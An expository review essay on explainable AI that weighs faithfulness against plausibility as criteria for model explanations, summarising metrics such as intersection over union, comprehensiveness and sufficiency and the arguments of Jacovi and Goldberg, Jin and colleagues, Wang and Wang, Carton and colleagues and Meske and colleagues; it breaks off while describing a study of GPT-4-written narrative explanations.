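# Whether Explanations of AI Decisions Should Aim to Be Plausible

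## Faithfulness, plausibility and how each is measured

Explainable AI is a field that tries to give people reasons for the decisions of machine-learning models. A modern neural network computes its output from millions or more learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which take a model and one of its decisions and produce something a person can follow. They judge these explanations mainly by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what produced the model's output, and their plausibility, which is how convincing or reasonable they seem to people. Researchers broadly agree that faithfulness matters but disagree about whether explanations should also aim to be plausible.

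Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Nearly all the reviews mentioning Cannes in its training data were favourable, and it now relies mostly on the festival's name. It labels this review positive: "Shown at Cannes last spring. The acting is superb." One explanation method marks "acting" and "superb" as the words that mattered, and another marks "Cannes". The second explanation is accurate, but almost any reader will prefer the first, which marks the words a person would have relied on.

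Accuracy alone may not make an explanation useful, since a person who sees only "Cannes" may not know what to make of it. Reasonable-looking marks might also be a sign that the model has learned something sensible. But a convincing explanation can lead someone to accept a decision on grounds that played no part in it. Researchers disagree about whether explanation methods should aim for plausibility. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train them to be faithful and plausible at once, while Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise them at all.

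### Highlights and written explanations

Both explanations of the film review are highlight explanations, which mark the words or image regions that supposedly mattered to a prediction. Most such methods give every word an importance score and mark the highest scorers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to get the scores. A method can delete or mask a word and record how much the model's output changes. It can use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. It can fit a simple, readable model that approximates the complicated one near a single input, as the widely used method LIME does. Or it can use attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to the next stage.

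A written explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, such as "The review is positive because it praises the acting." This is easier to understand than a set of marked words, and it can mention things that are not in the input. It can also be less faithful to how the model reached its decision. One method adds a separate component trained on explanations people have written. This training makes the component better at writing what a person would write, but does not tie its sentences to the calculation that produced the label.

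### Two properties that many papers ran together

The standard statement of the distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that many authors confused the two and that most never said which one they were testing.

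They thought this dangerous and gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, and legal consequences follow from it. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be "the worst-case scenario" here, whereas one that looked like nonsense would at least put the judge on guard.

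Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by looking at the explanation. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So when researchers ask volunteers whether an explanation is good, the answers measure plausibility, whatever the researchers meant to measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) recounts a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that heatmaps explaining an image classifier can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The outlines of a bird look like a good reason for the label "bird", even if they have nothing to do with how the classifier chose it.

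Testing whether people perform better with the explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and make better decisions. The system would be useful, even though none of its highlights would accurately describe what the model did. The users' results reflect a correlation between plausibility and correct predictions, and any amount of that correlation will help them.

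Faithfulness and plausibility both come in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions.

### Measuring plausibility

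Researchers measure plausibility in two ways, which Jin and colleagues call its broad and narrow senses. For the broad sense, annotators see the explanation and rate whether it makes sense as grounds for the prediction. For the narrow sense, researchers compare the explanation with a human rationale, meaning the words or regions that a person marked as the reason for a label. The narrow measure is a proxy for the broad one, and it is far more common because once people have marked a dataset, a program can score any number of explanation methods against it.

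The usual score for the match is intersection over union. If $H$ is the set of words the person marked and $E$ the set the method marked, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they share nothing. Suppose the person marks "acting is superb" and the method marks only "acting" and "superb". They share two words out of three, so the score is about 0.67. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets with human rationales, counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match, because a single extra word would spoil an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

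An explanation can be plausible in one sense but not the other. A reader may be satisfied with a highlight that no annotator chose, because a long review usually offers several good reasons for the same label. Annotators still agree with one another fairly well. For the film reviews in the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This doesn't settle whether a model's reasons should be compared with human rationales.

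### Measuring faithfulness

For faithfulness there is no answer sheet, so researchers experiment on the model. If the marked words really drove the prediction, removing them should shake the model's confidence, and keeping only them should leave it more or less intact. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two ideas into the measures that have since become common. Write $p(x)$ for the probability the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and $r$ for the marked words. Then

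$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the marked words deleted. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the model needed those words. The second name is confusing: *low* sufficiency is good, because it means the marked words alone bring the model to nearly the same confidence. Comprehensiveness can even be negative, which happens when the model becomes more confident after losing its supposed reasons.

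In the review example, a person and the first explanation method both mark "acting" and "superb", so the overlap is 1, a perfect plausibility score in the narrow sense. The explanation would still score poorly on both tests of faithfulness if the model's confidence in "positive" were 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 with those two words deleted and 0.55 on those two words alone. Comprehensiveness would be 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, meaning that deleting the words barely lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, meaning that the two words alone are not enough to produce the model's original confidence.

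For the highlight on "Cannes", suppose the model's confidence falls to 0.58 without the word and is 0.84 with the word alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.32 and sufficiency 0.06. Both are much better than for the other highlight, but the overlap with the human rationale is 0. A researcher who chose between the two methods by overlap would choose the one that misidentifies what this model relied on.

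These numbers are invented, but DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of the same reversal in real models. They trained one classifier for each dataset and scored its words by several methods. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with human rationales better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), on a measure that is higher when a method ranks the human-marked words above the rest. Random scores got 0.259. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), and the two were nearly equal on sufficiency. The reversal did not appear on a dataset where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. There, LIME scored higher on both agreement (0.513 against 0.395) and comprehensiveness (0.437 against 0.105). Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes go together and sometimes do not, and a researcher cannot tell which is the case from a plausibility score alone.

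The faithfulness scores also need some caution, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Four combinations and two hazards

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. If the model relies on "acting" and "superb", a highlight on those words is both faithful and plausible. If it relies on "Cannes" instead, a highlight on "acting" and "superb" is still plausible but not faithful, while a highlight on "Cannes" is faithful but not plausible. A highlight on "last" and "the" would be neither faithful nor plausible.

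*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a plausible explanation as one that makes the model's prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the explanation is plausible, whether it is faithful and whether the prediction is correct. These cases have quite different effects on someone deciding whether to go along with the model.

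| Explanation | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The reader accepts a correct label and knows what drove it | The reader sees the model's real grounds, finds them convincing and may accept an error |
| Faithful, not plausible | The reader learns of an odd habit in the model but may reject a correct label | The odd grounds put the reader on guard |
| Plausible, not faithful | The reader accepts a correct label with a false picture of the model | The reader gets a false picture of the model and may accept an error |
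| Neither | The reader may reject a correct label and learns nothing true about the model | The reader may escape the error, by luck |

This creates two hazards. First, an explanation can be convincing but unfaithful, so that people believe something untrue about how the model works. This matters even when the label is correct, because someone who thinks the model looks for praise of the acting will be badly surprised by how it labels a hostile review from Cannes. Second, an explanation can be convincing while the prediction it supports is wrong, which Jin and colleagues call a misleading explanation.

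The second hazard can arise even when an explanation is faithful. Suppose a review reads, "The acting is superb, which makes it sadder that nothing else works." A model that relies on the words "acting" and "superb" will label it positive. Highlighting those two words correctly shows the basis for the label and looks reasonable, but it supports a mistake. The two hazards therefore need different remedies. More faithful explanation methods would reduce false beliefs about the model, but they might not reduce the number of convincing explanations for wrong answers.

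Someone looking at a single explanation usually cannot tell whether the model, the explanation method, both or neither is flawed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with heatmaps for the four combinations of a sound or flawed model and a sound or faulty explanation method. A strange heatmap may be an accurate report of a strange model or a bad report of a good one. According to the paper, a person judging by visual plausibility reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases.

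### How common the plausibility standard is

Researchers often test explanation methods for plausibility. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They sorted the tests in those papers by twelve properties of a good explanation, separating plausibility, which they call "Coherence", from faithfulness, which they call "Correctness". Of the 312 papers, 181 (58%) included a quantitative evaluation. According to the count that Jin and colleagues take from the review, 68 of those 181 (37.6%) tested plausibility, more than tested any other property.

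That figure probably understates how much the field relies on plausibility. Nauta and colleagues found that another 33% of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look right. Choosing examples for that reason is also a plausibility test, though an unquantified one. Only 22% of the papers included a study with human participants, so even the claim that people find the explanations convincing often wasn't tested directly.

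Later reviewers have kept plausibility as a goal but ranked faithfulness above it. In a 2025 review, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and set out seven goals for explanations. One goal is plausibility, which means that explanations should "align with human expectations". Twelve of the groups serve plausibility, while 18 directly serve faithfulness, which they call fidelity and advise researchers to put first when in doubt. Surveys of language models, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), use the same two standards. In practice, the two are still not always measured separately. Measures in the 2025 review's most heavily referenced group, with 119 sources, compare explanations with a supposedly correct answer from an annotated or artificial dataset. Dembinsky and colleagues count this group towards both goals,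 though they caution that scores against human annotations tend to reflect plausibility.

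## Whether human reasons are a standard for a model's reasons

When researchers score an explanation against a human rationale, they treat what the person marked as the correct answer. It makes sense to judge a model's labels this way, because people decide what counts as a positive review. Critics of plausibility scores object that people have no such authority over the model's reasons.

### The objection step by step

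An explanation is a claim about a particular model. "The model relied on 'acting' and 'superb'" is true exactly when the model relied on those words, regardless of how people read reviews. The annotators usually know nothing about the model. Zaidan and Eisner published the film-review rationales in 2008, about a decade before anyone built the kind of language model that researchers now score against them.

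A model may also decide on grounds that no person would use. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, list several that earlier researchers had found in image classifiers, including textures, accidental features of the training data and changes to an image too small for people to see. An accurate explanation of such a model will look strange, so a low plausibility score may be due to the model rather than the explanation method. Wang and Wang add that explanations are partly meant to reveal mismatches between the model and human knowledge, because developers need to know about them to fix the model.

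Jin and colleagues treat this as a question of validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to measure. Real models contain errors, biases and shortcuts, and one main purpose of explaining a model is to reveal them. A score that falls whenever an explanation reveals a shortcut is a poor measure of how well the explanation serves that purpose.

Jin and colleagues argue that a model trained on human labels only partially copies the human knowledge behind them, as its mistakes show. This is their reply to the possible objection that such knowledge could be a standard for the model's reasons because the model learned from it. A program could become very good at predicting what reasons people would give without containing any information about the model.

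They also try to explain why plausibility seems such a natural test. People often judge one another's explanations by how plausible they sound, but they do so assuming that the explanation is related to how the speaker decided, and that good reasons tend to go with good decisions. Researchers have to check both assumptions for an AI system and its explanation method.

### Accurate explanations with bad scores

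Wang and Wang used a model that recognises handwritten digits and whose computation is fully known. For each digit from 0 to 9, it multiplies every pixel by a learned weight and adds up the products, then outputs the digit with the highest total. A list of these products explains each total exactly. Wang and Wang scored this explanation with the Pointing Game, a common plausibility test, and it passed every time. The test checks whether the highest-ranked pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object.

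They then changed the weight on the top-left corner pixel, far from any digit, so that it made the largest contribution to all ten totals. Every total rose by the same amount, so the model chose the same digits and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation still described the sum exactly.

This shows how fragile the Pointing Game is, but it is a less convincing example of people rejecting a good explanation. The corner pixel adds equally to every total, so it cancels out when the model compares them and plays no part in the choice of 7 over 1. Someone who asked why the model chose 7 over 1 would be right to find the explanation unhelpful. The explanation would also score poorly on a deletion test, since removing the pixel would not change the model's choice.

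Their other demonstration uses an untrained version of the image network VGG-16, whose internal numbers were random. It classified 0.102% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wang and Wang then adjusted the photographs, too slightly for people to notice, to push the network towards the right label. (Attackers use the same technique in reverse to make networks fail.) Accuracy rose to 99.956%, compared with 72.230% for a trained VGG-16 on the unadjusted photographs.

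Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network was responding to invisible adjustments, so a heatmap that highlighted the dog or the car would have given a false picture of it. Anyone judging Grad-CAM by the untrained network's heatmaps would call it a bad method, but Wang and Wang establish that these odd-looking heatmaps do not prove it was inaccurate. They do not establish that it was accurate here.

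### A model that often did not need the question

Both of those models are artificial, but Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, looked for reasoning unlike a human's in a model trained in the normal way. They used RACE, a large reading-comprehension dataset whose items each have a passage, a question and several possible answers. Their model, based on the widely used language network BERT, was trained on complete items and got 65.7% of the held-out items right. They then replaced every held-out question with an empty string and ran the same trained model again.

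Without the question, the model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence in it fell by less than 0.1. Since 65.7% of its original answers were correct, the model chose the right answer both with and without the question on about 45% of all items.

A person asked to mark the important words in a reading test would almost certainly mark some in the question. If a model hardly needed the question, an accurate explanation of its answer might give those words little weight and so score poorly against the person's markings. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use human annotations as the ground truth for scoring explanation methods.

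The experiment supports that conclusion, though it doesn't show that the model ignored the questions. The answer changed on 36% of the items, so the question clearly mattered there. On the rest, the passage and options alone may have been enough, even if the model also used the question when it had one. Ju and colleagues also say that the model is obviously different from humans, but they report no test of how often people could guess the answer without the question. People probably could on some items. Still, if a model gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence without the question, nobody should assume in advance what its reasons are.

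### Human rationales on the tests of faithfulness

If human rationales were a good guide to models' reasons, they should do well on tests of faithfulness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this by treating the words people had marked as if they were the model's explanation. They used six datasets, including ones on film reviews, personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and fact-checking. They trained four types of model on each, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a neural network that was the most accurate of the four.

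The human rationales often scored poorly. Comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence when the marked words are removed, ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for RoBERTa and was far lower for the simple models. On sufficiency, which measures whether the marked words are enough by themselves, the rationales did worse with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. The marked words were the same in every comparison, and only the model changed. Scores also changed during a single model's training, even after its accuracy had settled. This is what one would expect if different models, and the same model at different times, use different parts of the text.

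Carton and colleagues also found that the words people marked were often very good evidence for the correct label. On four of the six datasets, a model was more accurate when given only those words than when given the whole text, in some cases after retraining on the shortened texts. So the annotators had generally picked the right words for the task, but those words were a poor guide to what a model trained on full texts was using.

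Low scores can also come from incomplete human rationales rather than strange models. In one Wikipedia comment containing two insults, the annotator marked only one. Deleting that insult barely affected the model's confidence because the other was still there, so comprehensiveness was only 0.001. Sometimes the measure is at fault. The annotator marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", yet this empty rationale scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency, because the model classifies a comment as harmless unless it detects an attack. Carton and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the scores for what the model predicts from an empty text.

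Tests of faithfulness also have a more serious problem. Ju and colleagues point out that deleting words and watching the output is itself an explanation method, so the test partly measures how closely one method resembles another. They compared three methods on the same sentiment model by changing words according to each method's ranking and recording the average drop in the model's confidence, with a bigger drop counting as better. The method that scored best depended on how they changed the words.

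| How the test changes words | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Blanks out the unimportant ones | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best when the test changed the text in the same way the method does. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg considers likely replacements, and HEDGE blanks out the surrounding words. In *Position*, a 2024 paper calling for formal definitions of a correct explanation, Haufe and colleagues likewise argue that popular faithfulness measures encourage methods that mark irrelevant features. They want researchers to test methods on data for which the right explanation is known.

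Human rationales are not a better standard than tests of faithfulness to the model, though defenders of plausibility could fairly say that those tests have serious problems. A deletion test runs the model, so its result can change when the model changes, whereas a given highlight overlaps with a human rationale by the same amount whichever model it describes.

### What the causal diagram shows

Jin and colleagues go further and argue that plausibility cannot even indicate faithfulness. They use a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it helps to determine. The model and the explanation method together determine the explanation. Plausibility then comes from comparing the explanation with a human one, and faithfulness from comparing it with the model. In symbols,

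$$P = s(E, H) \qquad F = g(E, M)$$

where $P$ is plausibility, $F$ is faithfulness, $E$ is the AI explanation, $H$ is the human explanation, $M$ is the model, and $s$ and $g$ are whatever scoring procedures the researcher uses. If $E$ stays fixed, $P$ can vary only with $H$, and $F$ only with $M$. Provided that $H$ and $M$ are unrelated, learning one score then gives no information about the other. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

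Readers will like the highlight on "acting" and "superb" just as much if the model relies on other words, so their approval is not evidence that the highlight is accurate.

That is a good argument about a single explanation, but it does not rule out a correlation across many explanations. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older, and the link largely disappears among children of the same age. Jin and colleagues' argument considers one fixed explanation, which is like considering only children of the same age. A researcher comparing explanation methods looks at different explanations, and since $P$ and $F$ both depend on $E$, they may well be correlated.

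Whether they do depends on the model. Choosing the most plausible explanation gives the right result if the model relies on the words that people would choose, and the wrong one if it relies on "Cannes". The diagram fits both cases. DeYoung and colleagues' results on sentence pairs resemble one case, and their results on film reviews resemble the other.

The independence also requires the human explanation and the model to be unrelated. Jin and colleagues give a reason to doubt this when they write elsewhere in the paper that a model's prediction process is grounded in training data and human prior knowledge. If so, people and models have learned partly from the same source. A word that people consider important is then somewhat more likely to be one the model uses, and agreement with people can be some evidence of faithfulness even for a single fixed explanation. So the diagram doesn't show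 that plausibility is useless as evidence of faithfulness.

### Better models and more agreeable explanations

In the more practical part of their argument, Jin and colleagues consider what a rise in plausibility means. They picture each explanation as a point on a chart, with the chance that the prediction is correct on the horizontal axis and plausibility on the vertical axis. Misleading explanations, which look convincing but support wrong predictions, are in the upper left. A researcher can raise the average plausibility by training the model, changing the explanation method, or doing both.

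Suppose first that the researcher changes only the model, training it to use features that people consider relevant. For film reviews, this could mean adding hostile reviews from Cannes until the festival's name no longer predicts the label. If the explanation method now marks "acting" where it used to mark "Cannes", that is probably because the model has changed, and its predictions on new reviews should also have improved. On the chart, the points move up and to the right. Jin and colleagues accept this use of human reasons as legitimate. Researchers often call it making a model "right for the right reasons".

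Now suppose the researcher leaves the model alone and replaces the explanation method with one whose highlights look more human. Overlap with the human rationale may rise from 0 to 1, but every prediction stays the same, including the wrong ones. The points move straight up, some into the misleading region. The model still relies on "Cannes", and the new highlights make this harder to notice.

When the researcher trains the model and the explanation method together, the result depends on which changes more. Jin and colleagues say that the model's learning should drive the process, and that plausibility should rise no faster than the quality of the predictions. This is hard to turn into a test because plausibility and prediction quality are different quantities, so "faster" has no natural meaning. A single plausibility score for the combined system also doesn't show how much of the gain came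 from the model.

Even when only the model has changed, we can conclude that it has improved only if the explanation method is reasonably faithful. A method that just traces outlines would give the same heatmap before and after the training. It is safer to check the model's behaviour, for instance whether it still changes its label when someone adds "Cannes" to a review. Jin and colleagues think confusion between these situations explains much of plausibility's appeal. People correctly see that a model with sensible reasons tends to get plausible explanations, but wrongly infer that researchers should choose explanation methods for their plausibility.

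### When agreement with people is evidence

The best reply to the measurement objection, which Ju and colleagues concede, supports a weaker claim than the practice it defends requires. Many explanation methods work by deleting words or computing gradients and never use human annotations. If such a method still marks the same words as people do, the model's own process is a natural candidate for the source of the agreement.

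The strength of this evidence depends on $s$, the chance that the model relied on the words people would mark, and $u$, the chance that an unfaithful explanation would match those words. Suppose, for simplicity, that every explanation is either faithful or not, and that a faithful one matches the human marks if and only if the model relied on the marked words. Then, by Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by $s/u$, and a mismatch multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-u)$.

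The following invented figures show the effect on someone who starts out thinking that the explanation is 50% likely to be faithful.

| Model and method | $s$ | $u$ | Chance of being faithful after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model, method that rarely matches by accident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Strange model, same method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% | 47% |
| Sensible model, method inclined to match people | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
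| Strange model, method inclined to match people | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

In the top row, agreement with people is excellent evidence. With a strange model, the researcher learns almost nothing from a mismatch, the situation that worries Wang and Wang. In the bottom row, a match is a bad sign.

So the inference holds when the model probably uses sensible features and the method has no easy way of matching people except by describing the model. A method can fail the second condition even if it has never seen human rationales. An edge detector has never seen any, but it would do well on the Pointing Game. Researchers can check for this problem by running the method on an untrained network. Wang and Wang's heatmaps happen to provide this check for Grad-CAM. Its neat highlighting disappeared when the network was untrained, so Grad-CAM was not just outlining objects regardless of the network.

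It is harder to know whether the model uses sensible features, since that is usually what the explanation is meant to reveal. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label, training a model that does well on it, and checking whether the explanation method finds that feature. But this tests the method against a known fact about the model, and human opinion matches that fact only because the researchers designed the dataset that way. They must then assume that a method that works on the artificial model will also work on the one they care about.

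Repeated use also weakens the evidence. Jin and colleagues note that selecting explanation methods by their plausibility scores is a form of optimisation, even if no method trains on human rationales. If researchers try fifty methods and keep those that agree best with people, they will keep some that are faithful to sensible models and some that match people for other reasons, which raises $u$ in the table. Agreement is therefore better evidence when researchers notice it after choosing a method than when they chose the method for it.

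### From advising against plausibility to asking researchers to stop

Before Jin and colleagues opposed plausibility, their group's paper *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) made it one of two clinical requirements for explanations, alongside faithfulness. It argued that doctors check AI decisions, and catch possible errors, by judging how plausible the explanations are.

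By the June 2024 version of their critique, they did not recommend using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. The May 2025 version, which they call a position paper, says that the research community "should stop using plausibility" for either purpose and calls the practice unscientific and unethical. It supports this with theorems about the accuracy of people working with AI and with reanalyses of medical data.

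Even in the stronger wording, Jin and colleagues give plausibility a role, as "a means, not as an end". Researchers may measure it to find out whether an explanation method gives plausible explanations mostly for correct predictions and implausible ones for mistakes. The 2022 paper proposed a similar use for doctors. Jin and colleagues no longer hold that a more plausible explanation is, other things being equal, a better one.

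The field has not generally followed them. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review appeared a month after the May 2025 version, still include plausibility among the goals of an explanation because, they say, it makes people more willing to accept explanations and better able to interpret them. That is a claim about the reader, and it could be true even if human rationales are no standard for what went on in the model.

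## What plausibility gives the person reading an explanation

Defenders of plausibility argue that people understand an explanation better when it fits what they already know. They also argue that an explanation has to suit its audience because explaining is a form of communication, and that people are more willing to use a system whose explanations make sense to them.

### Understanding an explanation

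SHAP is a widely used explanation method that divides a model's score for one case among the facts the model received. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that recommends changing a patient's medication dose and explains the recommendation with SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. Even if these numbers describe the calculation perfectly, a nurse can't learn from them why kidney function matters to the dose. "The patient's kidneys clear this drug slowly, so it could build up" would connect the recommendation to something the nurse has learned.

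*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful, because plausibility is important to how people make sense of things. If that were right, nobody could understand an implausible explanation.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues give a counterexample. A model sorts photographs into bees and flies, and a heatmap shows which part of a photograph mattered. To follow the explanation, a reader has to work out what feature the highlighted area shows and why that feature points to a bee. Jin and colleagues compare three explanations:

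- A heatmap covers an area with no recognisable feature of a bee. The reader can't work out either step, so the explanation is neither plausible nor understandable.
- A heatmap covers much of the area that a person would mark. The reader can now fill in both steps from what they know about bees, although some doubt remains. A patch over the insect's body doesn't show whether the model used the stripes, the wings or the shape.
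- A heatmap comes with a few words saying that the highlighted features belong to the flower. A flower is a poor reason for calling an insect a bee, and the overlap with the human marking is low. But the reader understands at once what the model did.

Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary, so an implausible explanation can still be clear. Their claim of sufficiency depends on an assumption they make at this point in the argument, that the explanations are reasonably faithful. If the model used the flower and the heatmap marked the bee, the reader would follow the explanation easily but misunderstand the model.

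The example is a thought experiment that Jin and colleagues did not test on readers. Only the third explanation has words, so the example shows that clear wording can make up for an implausible reason, but not whether plausibility would still help if all three explanations were equally clear. Someone or something also has to write the words, and Jin and colleagues leave open how to check that such a mixed explanation is faithful.

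The flower explanation is easy to understand partly because everybody knows what a flower is. A model that relied on a pixel pattern too faint to see would be much harder to explain in a few words. So the argument from understanding is partly right. An explanation has to use concepts the reader has, but it can give reasons the reader would not have given.

Jin and colleagues say that their point applies mainly to plausibility scores computed from overlap with human markings. When people rate plausibility instead, the result depends on what researchers ask them. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, quote another definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, who describe plausibility as how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model's decision process. That is different from making the prediction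 convincing. A reader could believe that the model used the flower while thinking the flower was a terrible reason to say "bee". To learn from an explanation, the reader has to believe that it describes how the model decided, but doesn't have to think the model's reasons are good. Rizzo and colleagues call plausibility important "yet not indispensable".

Jin and colleagues also worry that researchers who reward plausible features may put less effort into other ways of making explanations clear, such as adding text to heatmaps. They fear these researchers may also discard explanations that could teach people something new, since a discovery would not match what people already mark.

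### Explaining as communication

The second claim draws heavily on Miller's 2019 survey of what the social sciences know about explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer gives only the few causes that answer that question for them. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank said no rather than yes. A list of twenty contributions to a credit score doesn't really tell them, even if every number is correct.

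*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which sets out a rubric for grading explanations, cites Miller's point that people consider an explanation better when its claims seem true or likely to them. The rubric therefore lets a grader mark down a justification whose evidence seems implausible, though the paper also notes a concern that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception.

Every explanation leaves things out, so whoever designs an explanation method needs a rule for choosing what to keep. The listener's knowledge and expectations seem a sensible guide, which is a good argument for aiming at plausibility.

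Meske and colleagues propose an approach called "Explanatory AI", in which explanations put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Ordinary explainable AI addresses the question "How did the model arrive at this output?", whereas Explanatory AI addresses "Why does this make sense?" Meske and colleagues expect language models to write most of these explanations. The approach is meant to complement existing methods, which developers and auditors would go on using.

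Meske and colleagues interviewed six AI experts, and both interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples, plain language, videos, translations and advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague. They also wanted explanations tied to the patient in front of them, and none asked how an algorithm worked. Meske and colleagues turned these findings into ten design principles and drew five sample screens, but did not test the screens on users.

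The interviews are good evidence of what these staff found hard, but much weaker evidence for plausibility, because most of the requests were for clarity. Short steps and plain German would make an implausible explanation easier to follow too. Many of the staff's comments also concerned paperwork and training rather than an AI decision they had to accept or reject. Someone who has never been given a wrong dose recommendation has had little reason to ask how the system produces its recommendations. Worryingly, one fieldwork note records that some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation", even when they did not fully understand the system's logic.

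Meske and colleagues are more careful about accuracy than their slogan suggests. In the version a journal accepted in September 2026, they list plausibility as one of five separate criteria, along with fidelity to whatever the explanation claims to describe, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for acting responsibly. They acknowledge that people can understand an explanation and still find it implausible, particularly when it challenges what they believe. They also allow an explanation to leave out detail, but not to give a reason that its source does not support.

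For the film review from Cannes, this rule allows an explanation to omit that "spring" changed the score slightly, but not to claim that "superb" decided the label. A harder case would be a model that relied almost entirely on "Cannes" and very slightly on "superb". The explanation "The word 'superb' counted in the review's favour" would then be true and agreeable, but badly misleading. It would still pass the test Meske and colleagues propose, which is whether what an explanation says is true. They offer a better safeguard by separately requiring experts in the field to decide which factors an explanation must always mention.

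The rule also depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. Explanatory AI's explanations must be faithful to the decision model when it works alongside one, but when it works alone they need only be faithful to medical sources or other background knowledge. The sentence about slow kidneys could then be true, well sourced and helpful without telling the reader anything about why a model recommended the dose. Anyone who asks why a recommendation makes sense is also assuming that the recommendation is a sensible one.

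Treating explanation as a conversation also risks misleading readers about how a model works. Rizzo and colleagues report Miller's point that people explain one another's behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not these were the real causes. Readers are likely to explain a model's behaviour the same way. If a heatmap highlights a bee, they may conclude that the model knows what bees look like, when the heatmap shows at most which pixels mattered. An explanation designed to fit human expectations makes that mistake easier to make.

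### Stories about loans, students and lighthouses

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of this kind on readers. They gave GPT-4 a case, another model's prediction for it and the output of an ordinary explanation method, and had it write a short narrative. For the stories based on SHAP, they asked for a plausible, fluent account of why that model could have made its prediction. GPT-4 had to focus on the largest SHAP values, use at most eight sentences and end with a summary.

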